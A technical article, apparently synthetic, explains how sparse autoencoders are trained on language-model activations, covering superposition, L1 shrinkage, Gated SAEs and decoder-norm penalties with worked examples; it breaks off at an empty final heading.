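# Training sparse autoencoders on large language models: TopK, JumpReLU and auxiliary losses

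## How a sparse autoencoder works and how the first ones were trained

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to break another network's internal activity into simpler parts. When that other network is a language model, called the subject model, the SAE takes the list of numbers the model computes at one point while processing a word and rewrites it as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction corresponds to one recognizable concept, such as Arabic script or the Golden Gate Bridge.

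Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a method in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how a neural network computes its outputs. In October 2023, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) trained SAEs with up to 131,072 dictionary entries on a one-layer language model. By mid-2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) had trained an SAE with 34 million entries on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models, and *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) had trained one with 16 million on OpenAI's GPT-4. These larger SAEs required changes to much of the 2023 training recipe.

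### Activations, the residual stream and superposition

A transformer, the architecture behind these language models, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. A stack of layers then processes the vectors. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which passes each token's vector through a wide row of units called neurons. The numbers these components produce for a given text are called the model's activations.

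The layers pass information to each other through the residual stream, a term used in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). At any depth, a token's residual stream is the sum of its original vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. Each layer applies a linear map to this sum to get its input, then adds its output back to the stream. The stream may have hundreds of dimensions in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. An MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

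Many of a model's neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, which makes single neurons hard to use as units for interpreting the model. One neuron in the model that Bricken and colleagues studied responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A common explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features (concepts or properties of the input) than it has dimensions, so the features have to share dimensions.

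Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed this happening in very small networks. They trained a network to store five features in two dimensions and varied how often each feature was present. When the features were present most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. Larger spaces leave far more room for sharing dimensions. A space of n dimensions has only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. Sharing dimensions causes interference, because activity along one direction looks like faint activity along its neighbours.

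*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), uses an example to show why it matters that features are rare. Two features, each either on or off, are stored in a single number, with the first adding 1 and the second subtracting 1. A positive value means the first feature is on, and a negative value means the second is on. The code fails only when both are on and cancel. If each is independently on for one token in a hundred, both are on for one token in ten thousand. Reading the features back this well requires a nonlinear step such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The best linear decoder explains half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are.

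The evidence that real language models work this way is less direct. Shi and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, because rotating two perpendicular features by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features even though the features stay perpendicular. "Toy Models of Superposition" (2022) says it is very unclear what generalizes from its small networks to real ones. People who train SAEs adopt superposition as a working assumption and judge it partly by what the SAEs find.

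### From activations to latents

One could try to train language models without superposition. Bricken and colleagues tried this, even allowing only one neuron to be active at a time, but the neurons stayed polysemantic. To see why, suppose four equally common features never occur together, each predicts a different next token, and the model has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron turns on only for the first feature, the average prediction loss is (3/4) ln 3, about 0.82. If it turns on for either of the first two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training on next-token prediction therefore favors the polysemantic neuron.

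That left the option of decomposing the activations of a trained model, a problem known as dictionary learning. The task is to recover a long vector of feature values from a much shorter vector of activations, which is possible only because most of the feature values are zero. The exact problem is NP-hard (no efficient general algorithm is known), and the classic approximate methods use iterative searches. Bricken and colleagues chose the simpler SAE because it can train on billions of examples and because it resembles an MLP block, which makes it less likely to extract information that the subject model could not access.

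For an activation vector **x** with n entries and a dictionary of m latents, the SAE computes

$$\mathbf{f} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d)+\mathbf{b}_e\big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_d\,\mathbf{f}+\mathbf{b}_d .$$

The left-hand equation is the encoder. Each row of the matrix $W_e$ is one latent's encoder vector, and the value inside the ReLU is that latent's pre-activation. The right-hand equation is the decoder. Each column of the matrix $W_d$ is one latent's decoder vector, and the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is a bias plus the sum of the decoder vectors, each multiplied by its latent's activation. Many papers call the latents "features", but it is better to keep the two words separate, because researchers want to find out whether a latent captures a feature of the subject model.

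Training in 2023 minimized, averaged over tokens, the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{f}\rVert_1 .$$

The first term of the loss is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the latent activations multiplied by a coefficient λ. Researchers want to keep the number of active latents small, but a count has no useful gradient, so they penalize the sum instead. This also shrinks the activations of latents that should be active. Values of λ from different papers are not directly comparable, because the coefficient's effect depends on the scale of the activations and on whether the squared error is a sum or a mean over the vector's entries. For example, Bricken and colleagues used 0.004 in their widest run, while Templeton and colleagues used 5.

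A small example shows how the reconstruction error and the sparsity penalty combine. The activation vector has two entries and the dictionary has three latents, with decoder vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), all of length 1. The encoder vectors are the same three, the encoder biases are −5, −5 and −0.1, and the decoder bias is (1, 1). For the activation (4, 5), subtracting the decoder bias leaves (3, 4). The pre-activations are 3 − 5 = −2, 4 − 5 = −1 and 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 − 0.1 = 4.9. The ReLU sets the first two to zero, so one latent is active, and the reconstruction is (1, 1) + 4.9 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.94, 4.92). The squared error is 0.06² + 0.08² = 0.01. With λ = 0.1 the penalty adds 0.49, for a total loss of 0.50. The first two latents, with activations of 3 and 4, could have reproduced the input exactly, but their penalty would have been 0.70, so the loss is lower with one active latent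 despite its small reconstruction error.

### How researchers measure an SAE

Nearly all comparisons of training recipes use the same three measurements. The first, L0, is the number of latents active on a token, usually averaged over many tokens. L0 is 1 in the example and was below 300 for the Claude 3 Sonnet SAEs.

Normalized squared error is the squared reconstruction error divided by the squared error from always predicting the mean activation. It is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for one no better than predicting the mean. If the mean activation in the example were (1, 1), predicting it would give a squared error of 3² + 4² = 25 on this token, and the normalized error would be 0.01/25, or 0.0004. Real SAEs have much higher normalized errors. Some papers instead report the share of variance explained, which is 1 minus the normalized error. Templeton and colleagues report at least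 65% for Claude 3 Sonnet, which corresponds to a normalized error of at most 0.35.

The size of the reconstruction error doesn't reliably show how much it affects the subject model's predictions, so researchers also measure that effect directly. They replace the activations at the chosen site with the SAE's output, run the later layers as usual, and record how much the next-token prediction loss rises. Papers often convert this rise into a percentage called loss recovered, where 100% means no rise and 0% means the same rise as setting the activations to zero. Bricken and colleagues recovered 79% with 4,096 latents, and 94.5% with 131,072 latents and a low L1 coefficient.

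Such percentages make an SAE look better than it is, especially on the residual stream, where zeroing the activations damages the model so badly that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison. Gao and colleagues' 16-million-latent SAE scores 98.2% on this measure, yet GPT-4 with its activations replaced by the SAE's reconstruction predicts text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Other researchers use the mean activation instead of zero as the baseline, which makes percentages from different papers hard to compare, so the raw increase in loss is a safer measure.

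All three numbers can improve without the latents becoming more meaningful. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token could reconstruct everything perfectly by having a latent for every possible activation, but researchers would learn nothing from it. The 2023 team looked for a single number to guide their work and did not find one, so they relied on a mixture of reconstruction error, counts of how often latents fired, toy problems with known answers, and reading through the latents by hand.

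### The 2023 recipe

*Towards Monosemanticity* trained its SAEs on the activations of the 512 MLP neurons in a one-layer transformer with a 128-dimensional residual stream. The team had trained this transformer on 100 billion tokens of the Pile, a public text collection. They expected such a small model to have fewer features, and its single layer made each latent's effect on the output nearly linear and so easy to check.

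To build the training data, the team ran the model on 40 million passages and recorded the activations at 250 tokens in each, which gave 10 billion vectors. They shuffled these so that every batch mixed many passages. Training used the Adam optimizer for 1 million steps with 8,192 vectors per step, or about 8 billion vectors in total, and no vector was used twice. The autoencoders ranged from 512 latents, one per neuron, to 131,072, or 256 per neuron. Most of the published analysis concerns a run with 4,096 latents.

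Besides the ReLU and the L1 penalty, the recipe had several parts that later work kept, changed or dropped:

- Every decoder vector had length 1. Otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty by shrinking activations and lengthening decoder vectors to match.
- The encoder subtracted the decoder bias from its input, as in the equations above. This is the pre-encoder bias. It started at the geometric median of the data, and on toy problems with a bias the SAE failed without it.
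- The encoder and decoder had separate weights. Three latents for base64 text (a way of writing binary data as letters and digits) had similar decoder vectors, but their encoder vectors tilted away from one another, which helped to tell the three cases apart.
- Four times during the first 100,000 steps, the team re-initialized dead latents, those that had stopped activating, and pointed them at inputs that the SAE reconstructed badly.

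The evidence for the individual parts is thin. Bricken and colleagues say that they added the modifications at different times, that the modifications can interact, and that they offer intuition and anecdote instead of rigorous ablations (experiments that remove one part at a time). The recipe as a whole worked well on this model. For example, one latent responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. One author scored latents and neurons for interpretability without knowing which was which. The median neuron scored 0 out of 14 and the median sample from a latent scored 12, though the comparison covered only 162 latents and neurons in all. Of the 4,096 latents, 168 were dead, and another 292 were active on fewer than one token in a million.

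Cunningham and colleagues had arrived at the method independently and published *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) a month earlier. Nobody yet knew whether the method would work on a model that people actually used.

### Three meanings of scale

When a paper reports that a problem appears "at scale", "scale" may refer to any of three quantities. The first is dictionary width, the number of latents. The researcher chooses the width, so it is not an estimate of how many features the subject model has. In the one-layer model, a dictionary of 512 latents had one latent for base64 text, a dictionary of 4,096 had three, and a dictionary of 16,384 had many more. A wide dictionary can also contain many unused latents. About 65% of the 34 million latents trained on Claude 3 Sonnet were dead at the end of training.

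The second is the size of the subject model. Gao and colleagues separated its effect from that of width by training SAEs on models of increasing size that share GPT-4's design. With 32 latents active per token, SAEs trained on larger models needed wider dictionaries to reach the same normalized error. A width that is enough for a small model may therefore be too small for a large one. Anthropic has not disclosed the size of Claude 3 Sonnet, so its SAE results cannot be compared precisely with others by model size.

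The third is the number of training tokens. The 2023 team found that more data made latents look sharper and easier to interpret, though they did not quantify this. Templeton and colleagues observe that training compute grows with the product of the number of latents and the number of steps, so with fixed compute, a wider SAE has to train on fewer tokens. Width has grown faster than data. The widest SAE of 2023 had roughly 61,000 training tokens per latent, while the GPT-4 SAE, trained on 40 billion tokens, had about 2,500.

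Between the one-layer experiments and GPT-4, all three quantities rose and the training site moved from MLP neurons to the residual stream. A difficulty that first appears in the 2024 runs could come from any of these changes. Identifying the cause requires experiments that vary one factor and hold the others fixed, such as training autoencoders of several widths on one subject model.

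## Why an L1 penalty shrinks activations, and the first repairs

The 2023 recipe penalizes the sum of the latent activations as a stand-in for the number of active latents. But the sum can fall while the number stays the same, for example when one activation drops from 3 to 2. An L1 penalty therefore lowers activations even where this makes the SAE no sparser. Researchers call the resulting underestimate of activations shrinkage, or feature suppression.

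### The arithmetic for one latent

Suppose a latent has a decoder vector of length 1, and the input is that vector multiplied by a true strength a. If the latent's activation is f, the loss is

$$(a-f)^2+\lambda f .$$

Suppose a latent's true value is a, and an activation of f gives a loss of (a − f)² + λf. The derivative with respect to f is −2(a − f) + λ, which is zero at f = a − λ/2. With λ = 2 and a true value of 3, the loss is lowest at f = 2, where it is 1 + 4 = 5. The accurate activation, f = 3, has a loss of 6. Since activations can't be negative, the latent outputs zero for any true value up to λ/2.

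The underestimate is the same size for strong and weak activations, so weak ones lose a larger share of their value. With λ = 2, a true value of 10 becomes 9, and 1.5 becomes 0.5. In this simple case, how often the feature occurs doesn't affect the underestimate, because the same trade-off applies each time.

Statisticians know this effect from the Lasso, a 1996 regression method that uses the same penalty and has "shrinkage" in its full name. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Chaudhry, Yano and Monod, 2026) describes SAE training as an attempt to approximate the Lasso's solution with a single encoder pass.

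### The encoder bias causes the same underestimate

A ReLU encoder can underestimate activations even without a penalty. Interference from other features on the same token often lifts a latent's pre-activation slightly above zero when its own feature is absent. A negative encoder bias removes these false activations, but it also lowers the correct ones, so a bias of −1 turns a true value of 3 into 2. For a single latent, an L1 penalty with coefficient λ has the same effect, since a ReLU encoder with a bias of −λ/2 gives the activation that minimizes the penalized loss at every feature strength.

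Lengthening the encoder vector corrects the underestimate at only one value. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* with a feature that is present half the time. The projection of the model's activation onto the encoder direction has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 when the feature is present, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 when it is absent. A latent with a threshold of 0 fires on half of the tokens that lack the feature. Raising the threshold to 1 cuts this to about 16%, but a projection of 2 then produces an activation of 1. Doubling the output restores the 2, but a projection of 1.5 then gives 1 and a projection of 3 gives 4. The Google DeepMind team offered this example as an intuition and did not test it on real activations.

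### Correcting the activations after training

Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, measured shrinkage on Pythia-70m, a small open language model with a 512-dimensional residual stream. They trained a narrow SAE, with 2,048 latents, on each of the model's six layers. In five of the layers, the reconstructions were on average only 84% to 89% as long as the original activations.

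These ratios somewhat overstate the problem. An SAE that misses part of its input tends to produce shorter vectors even if every activation is right. In the later conference version of their paper, *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan and colleagues use a measure that allows for this:

$$\gamma=\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,[\hat{\mathbf{x}}\cdot\mathbf{x}]} .$$

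γ is the single number that minimizes squared error when all reconstructions are divided by it. An SAE without shrinkage has γ = 1. If an SAE always outputs 2 when the true value is 3, γ is 2/3, or about 0.67.

To correct the shrinkage, Wright and Sharkey continued training without the sparsity penalty. They gave each latent a scaling factor between the encoder and the decoder, then trained some parameters and froze the rest. Every variant that trained part of the encoder, even just its biases, made far more latents active, since the loss no longer penalized activations. When they froze the encoder, the same latents fired as before.

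Training only the scaling factors reduced the squared error by 6%. It also closed 16% of the perplexity gap, which is how much the model's perplexity (the exponential of its average prediction loss) rises when the SAE's output replaces the activations. Training the decoder as well raised these figures to 9% and 24%. Continuing the original training for the same number of tokens brought almost no improvement, so the gains came from the change in method.

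The results only partly fit the one-latent formula. In layer 5, the amount by which fine-tuning raised a latent's average activation was almost uncorrelated with the latent's original strength (−0.08), as expected if the underestimate were constant. But the increase had a correlation of 0.57 with the logarithm of how often the latent fired, and the formula does not include frequency.

### Changing the shape of the penalty

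An alternative is to use a penalty that stops growing once a latent is clearly active. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) for February describe SAEs trained with the penalty

$$\frac{A}{B}\tanh(Bf)$$

on each activation f. The slope of this penalty is A at zero and approaches zero as f grows. A latent on the verge of firing therefore feels the same pressure as under L1, while a strongly active one feels almost none. With A = 2 and B = 1, the best activation for a true value of 3 is about 2.99, compared with 2 under an L1 penalty of the same initial slope.

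The tanh penalty often gave much better combinations of L0 and loss recovered than L1, but its latents were much harder to interpret, which Anthropic traced to a larger number of high-frequency latents. The team varied both parameters and made small changes to the architecture, but these didn't solve the problem, and they shelved the method. Anthropic presented the work as preliminary and published no figures, dictionary widths or subject models, so the size of the improvement is unknown. A tanh penalty returned in 2025 with the JumpReLU activation function.

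Other researchers tried related penalties:

- *Improving SAE’s by Sqrt()-ing L1 & Removing Lowest Activating Features* replaces each activation in the penalty with its square root. For a true value of 3 and λ = 2, this moves the best activation from 2 to about 2.70. Together with removing the lowest-activating latents, the change gave lower error with fewer active latents on layer 3 of Pythia-70M.
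- A method called p-annealing penalizes the sum of the activations raised to a power p, and lowers p toward zero during training. As p falls, the sum approaches a count of active latents. *Aligned Training* (2026) tests it with 4,096 latents on Pythia-160M, where about 27% of the latents ended up dead.
- Chaudhry and colleagues give every latent its own L1 coefficient, which is small for latents with a high average activation. They also add a penalty on the squared activations to make training more stable. This second penalty causes some shrinkage of its own, and in a synthetic test with 1,024 latents it slightly reduced the variance explained. On Pythia-70M and Llama 3.1 8B, they report reconstructions competitive with those of other methods.

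### Separating the decision to fire from the strength

The underestimate caused by the encoder bias needs a different fix, because the bias both determines whether a latent fires and shifts its activation when it does. *ProLU* (Taggart, 2024) removes the shift. If m is a latent's pre-activation before adding the bias b, ProLU outputs m when both m and m + b are positive, and zero otherwise. With a bias of −1, an m of 3 stays 3, and an m of 0.9 becomes 0.

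Small changes in the bias b almost never change ProLU's output, so the true gradient for b is zero. Taggart therefore used substitute gradients to train b, on activations from layer 6 of GPT-2 and with dictionaries 16 times as wide as the activation vectors. ProLU gave better combinations of sparsity and prediction loss than ReLU with either an L1 or a square-root penalty. Taggart was unsure why. The substitute gradients may have pushed training toward fewer active latents, and correct magnitudes may have contributed little. ProLU kept the sparsity penalty on the activations, so that source of shrinkage remained.

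Gated SAEs, which Rajamanoharan and colleagues published in April 2024, address both sources. Their encoder has one path that decides which latents fire and another that estimates how strongly:

$$\boldsymbol{\pi}=W_{\text{gate}}(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d)+\mathbf{b}_{\text{gate}},$$

$$\tilde{\mathbf{f}}=\mathbb{1}[\boldsymbol{\pi}>0]\odot\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{mag}}(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d)+\mathbf{b}_{\text{mag}}\big).$$

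Here 𝟙 is a step function that equals 1 where the gate value π is positive and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Two full encoders would need many more parameters and more compute, so the paths share their directions. Each row of $W_{\text{mag}}$ is the matching row of $W_{\text{gate}}$ multiplied by a learned positive number, exp(r). This leaves only two extra parameters per latent, r and the second bias. With this sharing, the encoder is equivalent to a single linear layer followed by a JumpReLU.

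The step function has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so the reconstruction error cannot train the gate. If the L1 penalty alone trained it, every gate would close. The loss therefore has three terms:

$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}(\tilde{\mathbf{f}})\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert\mathrm{ReLU}(\boldsymbol{\pi})\rVert_1+\lVert\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{frozen}}(\mathrm{ReLU}(\boldsymbol{\pi}))\rVert_2^2 .$$

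The first term trains the magnitudes and the decoder without penalizing the activations. The second applies the L1 penalty to the positive gate values. The third, the auxiliary term, trains those values to reconstruct the input, which pushes the gate to open when a feature is present. It uses a frozen copy of the decoder so that the penalized values do not influence the dictionary.

The gate values still shrink. With λ = 2 and a true value of 3, the sum of the last two loss terms is lowest at a gate value of 2. But only the gate value's sign affects the final output, so the magnitude path can still output 3.

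### How Gated SAEs performed

Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained Gated SAEs on the MLP neurons of a one-layer model, and on MLP outputs, attention outputs and the residual stream in several layers of Pythia-2.8B and Google's open model Gemma-7B. The auxiliary term adds 50% to the compute of a training step, so they compared each Gated SAE with a standard SAE that had 50% more latents. At most sites, the Gated SAE had 131,072 latents and the standard SAE had 196,608.

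The Gated SAEs offered a better trade-off between L0 and loss recovered at every site in Pythia-2.8B, and at all but one of the MLP-output and residual-stream sites in Gemma-7B. At many sites they needed about half as many active latents for the same loss recovered. Two runs on the residual stream of Gemma-7B's layer 20 are a close match:

| | Standard SAE | Gated SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary width | 196,608 | 131,072 |
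| Active latents per token (L0) | 27.8 | 12.3 |
| Loss recovered | 97.15% | 97.14% |
| Prediction loss with the SAE in place (2.54 without it) | 3.03 | 3.03 |
| Shrinkage measure γ | 0.879 | 0.997 |

Both SAEs still raise the model's prediction loss by about 0.49, a substantial increase despite the high percentages. In this pair, 88% of the standard SAE's latents were alive, so it had more working latents than the Gated SAE, but it still needed more than twice as many per token. In layer 6, however, most of the standard SAEs' latents were dead, which probably exaggerates the benefit of gating there.

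Unlike the tanh penalty, gating did not make the latents harder to interpret. Raters scored the interpretability of 342 latents as 0, 1 or 2, mostly without knowing which type of SAE each came from. Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. A separate significance test gave p = 0.06, so the study supports similar interpretability but doesn't establish an improvement.

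### How much of the penalty's cost is shrinkage

Gated SAEs differ from standard SAEs in more than activation size, so their advantage does not show how much harm shrinkage does. Gao and colleagues tested for shrinkage more directly. They used a trained encoder to find which latents were active on each token. Then, keeping those latents and the decoder fixed, they searched for the nonnegative activations that minimized squared error. If the encoder shrinks activations, the optimized values should be higher than the originals.

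Optimizing the activations raised them on average in ReLU SAEs. In SAEs that used TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents and needs no L1 penalty, the activations changed less and showed no upward trend. Optimization improved the reconstructions of both types and narrowed the gap between them, but the ReLU SAE still reconstructed worse than the TopK SAE, even with the best possible values for its chosen latents.

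Shrinkage probably explains only part of the ReLU SAE's improvement, because the search picks the best values for each token separately and so also corrects ordinary encoder errors. TopK SAEs improved too, although they had no shrinkage to remove.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion on their one-layer model. They froze a standard SAE's directions and trained only a new scale and shift for each latent. This removed the shrinkage but achieved only a small part of the improvement that a full Gated SAE of the same width did.

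The share was much larger in a toy experiment. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, repeated the test with 128 latents on a model that compresses 32 features into 8 dimensions. With about four latents active, optimization raised the L1 SAE's activations by 22.5% and closed 91% of its reconstruction gap, but lowered the TopK SAE's activations by only 0.05%. The toy model's small space may explain the larger share. Four adjustable values can correct much of an error in 8 dimensions, but a few dozen can correct much less in the hundreds or thousands of dimensions of a language model.

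In language models, then, the L1 penalty seems to do most of its harm by affecting which latents fire and which directions the SAE learns. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found signs of damage to the directions when they kept the decoders of trained SAEs but replaced the encoders with a stronger search algorithm. When the algorithm could use 10 latents per token, decoders from SAEs trained with about 100 active latents did better than decoders from SAEs trained with about 10. The best standard decoder came from an SAE with about 99 active latents, and the best Gated decoder, which was only marginally better, came from one with about 20. A strong L1 penalty therefore appears to make the SAE learn worse directions, which rescaling the activations afterwards cannot fix.

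## Decoder length: fixed norms or norm-weighted penalties

An SAE can lower an L1 penalty without becoming any sparser by making its activations smaller and its decoder vectors longer. This works because the penalty depends only on the activations, while each latent's contribution to the reconstruction is its activation multiplied by its decoder vector. Any recipe that uses an L1 penalty has to prevent this rescaling.

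### The loophole in numbers

In the worked example from the first section, the active latent had the encoder vector (0.6, 0.8), an encoder bias of −0.1 and the decoder vector (0.6, 0.8). Its activation was 4.9, so with λ = 0.1 the penalty was 0.49. If the encoder vector and bias are halved and the decoder vector is doubled to (1.2, 1.6), the activation falls to 2.45, but the latent still contributes 2.45 × (1.2, 1.6) = (2.94, 3.92) to the reconstruction. The squared error stays at 0.01, while the penalty falls to 0.245 and the total loss from 0.50 to 0.255.

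The same trick works with any positive factor c, because ReLU(z/c) = ReLU(z)/c. Multiplying all the decoder vectors by c and dividing the activations by c has the same effect as dividing λ by c, so a large enough c removes almost all pressure toward sparsity. In the example, using one latent gave a lower loss than using the other two, which could reproduce the input exactly but with a penalty of 0.70. With decoder vectors 100 times as long, the loss is 0.01 + 0.0049 = 0.0149 with one active latent and 0.007 with two, so training now favors the less sparse solution.

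### Fixing every decoder vector at length 1

Bricken and colleagues required every decoder vector to have length 1, which prevents the autoencoder from lowering its sparsity penalty by shrinking activations and lengthening decoder vectors to compensate. The simplest way to enforce this is to rescale the vectors after each optimizer step. But part of the gradient points along the decoder vector and mainly changes its length, which the rescaling then undoes. The Adam optimizer uses running averages of past gradients to set later steps, so this part of the gradient continues to influence training.

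The 2023 team therefore removed this part before passing the gradient to Adam. For a decoder vector **d** of length 1 with gradient **g**, the corrected gradient is

$$\mathbf{g}'=\mathbf{g}-(\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{d})\,\mathbf{d}.$$

For example, if **d** is (0.6, 0.8) and **g** is (1, 0), the corrected gradient is (0.64, −0.48), which is perpendicular to **d**. Bricken and colleagues report that this correction gave a "small but real" reduction in total loss, but they don't give a number.

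Rescaling is still necessary when the gradient is corrected. As *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) explains, even perpendicular updates change a vector's length over a long run. A perpendicular step of 0.1 from a vector of length 1 produces a vector of length √1.01, or about 1.005. Adam also scales each entry of the gradient separately, so its step may not be exactly perpendicular even when the gradient is. SAE implementations therefore commonly correct the gradient before the update and rescale the vector after it.

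### Penalizing activation times length

In April 2024, Anthropic dropped the constraint and changed the penalty instead. The new loss was

$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i\,\lVert\mathbf{d}_i\rVert_2 ,$$

where $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the decoder vector of latent i. Halving an activation and doubling its decoder vector no longer changes the penalty. In the example, the penalized quantity is 4.9 × 1 = 4.9 before the change and 2.45 × 2 = 4.9 after it.

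*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) calls this norm-weighted penalty the reparameterization-invariant L1 penalty because rescaling the SAE's parameters does not affect it. Templeton and colleagues used it for their Claude 3 Sonnet SAEs and defined a latent's activation as the product $f_i\lVert\mathbf{d}_i\rVert_2$. Because the decoder vectors can have any length, training needs neither the gradient correction nor the rescaling.

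### The same optimum by different routes

Fixing decoder lengths at 1 and weighting the L1 penalty by decoder length have the same best solution. If a latent's decoder vector has length ℓ, we can divide that vector by ℓ and multiply the latent's encoder vector and encoder bias by ℓ. The decoder vector then has length 1, the activation changes from f to ℓf, and the reconstruction stays the same. The plain L1 penalty on the new activation is λℓf, which equals the norm-weighted penalty on the old one. Every SAE with free decoder lengths therefore has an equivalent with unit lengths and the same loss.

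The norm-weighted penalty therefore does not reduce shrinkage. It lowers ℓf by λ/2, the same amount by which a plain L1 penalty lowers f. Anthropic listed shrinkage among the problems its new recipe had not solved.

If one method gives better SAEs in practice, the reason must come from how training proceeds. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) conjecture that removing part of the gradient adds noise to Adam's momentum, its running average of past gradients, and so makes training less efficient. This would favor free lengths. Bricken and colleagues (2023) found that removing this part lowered the loss, but they compared two ways of enforcing unit length and did not test free lengths, so the two claims are compatible.

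*Aligned Training* lists the freedom to rescale latents as one reason why SAEs trained from different random seeds learn different dictionaries. That would be an argument for fixing decoder lengths, although the paper uses the norm-weighted penalty. It compares dictionaries by cosine similarity, which ignores length, so the freedom to rescale could affect the measured differences only by changing which directions the SAE learns.

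The starting length may matter too. Anthropic started the decoder vectors at lengths between 0.05 and 1, and suggested 0.1 as a reasonable choice in most cases. Because the encoder vectors started as copies of the decoder vectors, using length 0.1 instead of 1 makes a latent's initial contribution to the reconstruction a hundred times smaller. This could help wide SAEs, since Anthropic found that the reconstruction loss at the start of training rises with dictionary width.

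Short decoder vectors also change direction faster. Adam's steps depend little on the scale of the gradient, so a step that turns a vector of length 1 by 0.1 degrees turns one of length 0.1 by about 1 degree. Any apparent benefit of the norm-weighted penalty could therefore come partly from starting with short vectors. Testing this would require runs that vary the starting length separately from the penalty.

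### What the experiments show

Anthropic's team believed that the new penalty, together with the free decoder lengths, was its most important change since *Towards Monosemanticity*. But the team had not ablated every decision, and it had made other changes too. It now initialized the encoder as a copy of the decoder, raised λ gradually from zero over the first 5% of training, and lowered the learning rate to zero over the last 20%. The team judged changes mainly by the training loss, and said it had not addressed in this work whether a lower loss was the right goal.

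The new recipe as a whole worked well on small models. With 131,072 latents and λ = 5, an SAE on the MLP neurons of a one-layer model recovered 96.4% of the loss with about 39 active latents per token. An SAE on the residual stream of a four-layer model recovered 90.4% with about 33. Fewer than 1% of the latents were dead after training, so the team stopped using resampling, the periodic re-initialization of dead latents. At large widths, the 2023 recipe had often produced higher losses, many dead latents or many nearly identical ones. But Anthropic published no matching runs with fixed decoder lengths, so these results do not show how much the penalty contributed.

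The norm-weighted penalty did not prevent dead latents at every width. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with it on Claude 3 Sonnet and found about 2% dead latents at a width of 1 million, 35% at 4 million, and 65% in the widest SAE.

Google DeepMind's experiments with Gated SAEs come closer to a controlled test. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained SAEs with 131,072 latents on Gemma 2 9B, at three kinds of site in each of three layers. The original Gated loss applied a plain L1 penalty to the positive gate values **π**, which decide which latents fire, and needed resampling. The modified loss is

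$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}(\tilde{\mathbf{f}})\rVert_2^2+\lambda\sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(\pi_i)\,\lVert\mathbf{d}_i\rVert_2+\lVert\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}(\mathrm{ReLU}(\boldsymbol{\pi}))\rVert_2^2 .$$

The team weighted the gate values in the loss by decoder length and let the auxiliary term, the last one in the equation, train the decoder, where the original had used a frozen copy. With a frozen copy, the new penalty would shorten the decoder vectors, and the auxiliary term, which uses those vectors to reconstruct the input, could not counteract this. Freezing the decoder in both terms also works, but freezing it in only one gives worse results.

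The modified loss gave a similar trade-off between L0 and prediction loss, and it made training simpler by removing the need for resampling. With the original loss, about 40% of the latents at layer 20 were dead despite resampling. Both versions raised λ gradually and started the encoder as a copy of the decoder, so neither technique explains the difference. It could come from the norm-weighted penalty, the unfrozen decoder or the starting length, which was 0.1 in the modified version.

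Fixed decoder lengths alone don't seem to cause dead latents. In the same study, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs with unit-length decoder vectors had few dead latents without resampling, though the TopK SAEs had an auxiliary loss to revive dead latents. Gao and colleagues trained ReLU SAEs to compare with TopK. They used resampling on GPT-2 small, and on GPT-4 they used free decoder lengths with a norm-weighted penalty and a gradually rising λ. These ReLU SAEs generally had few dead latents.

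### When there is no L1 penalty

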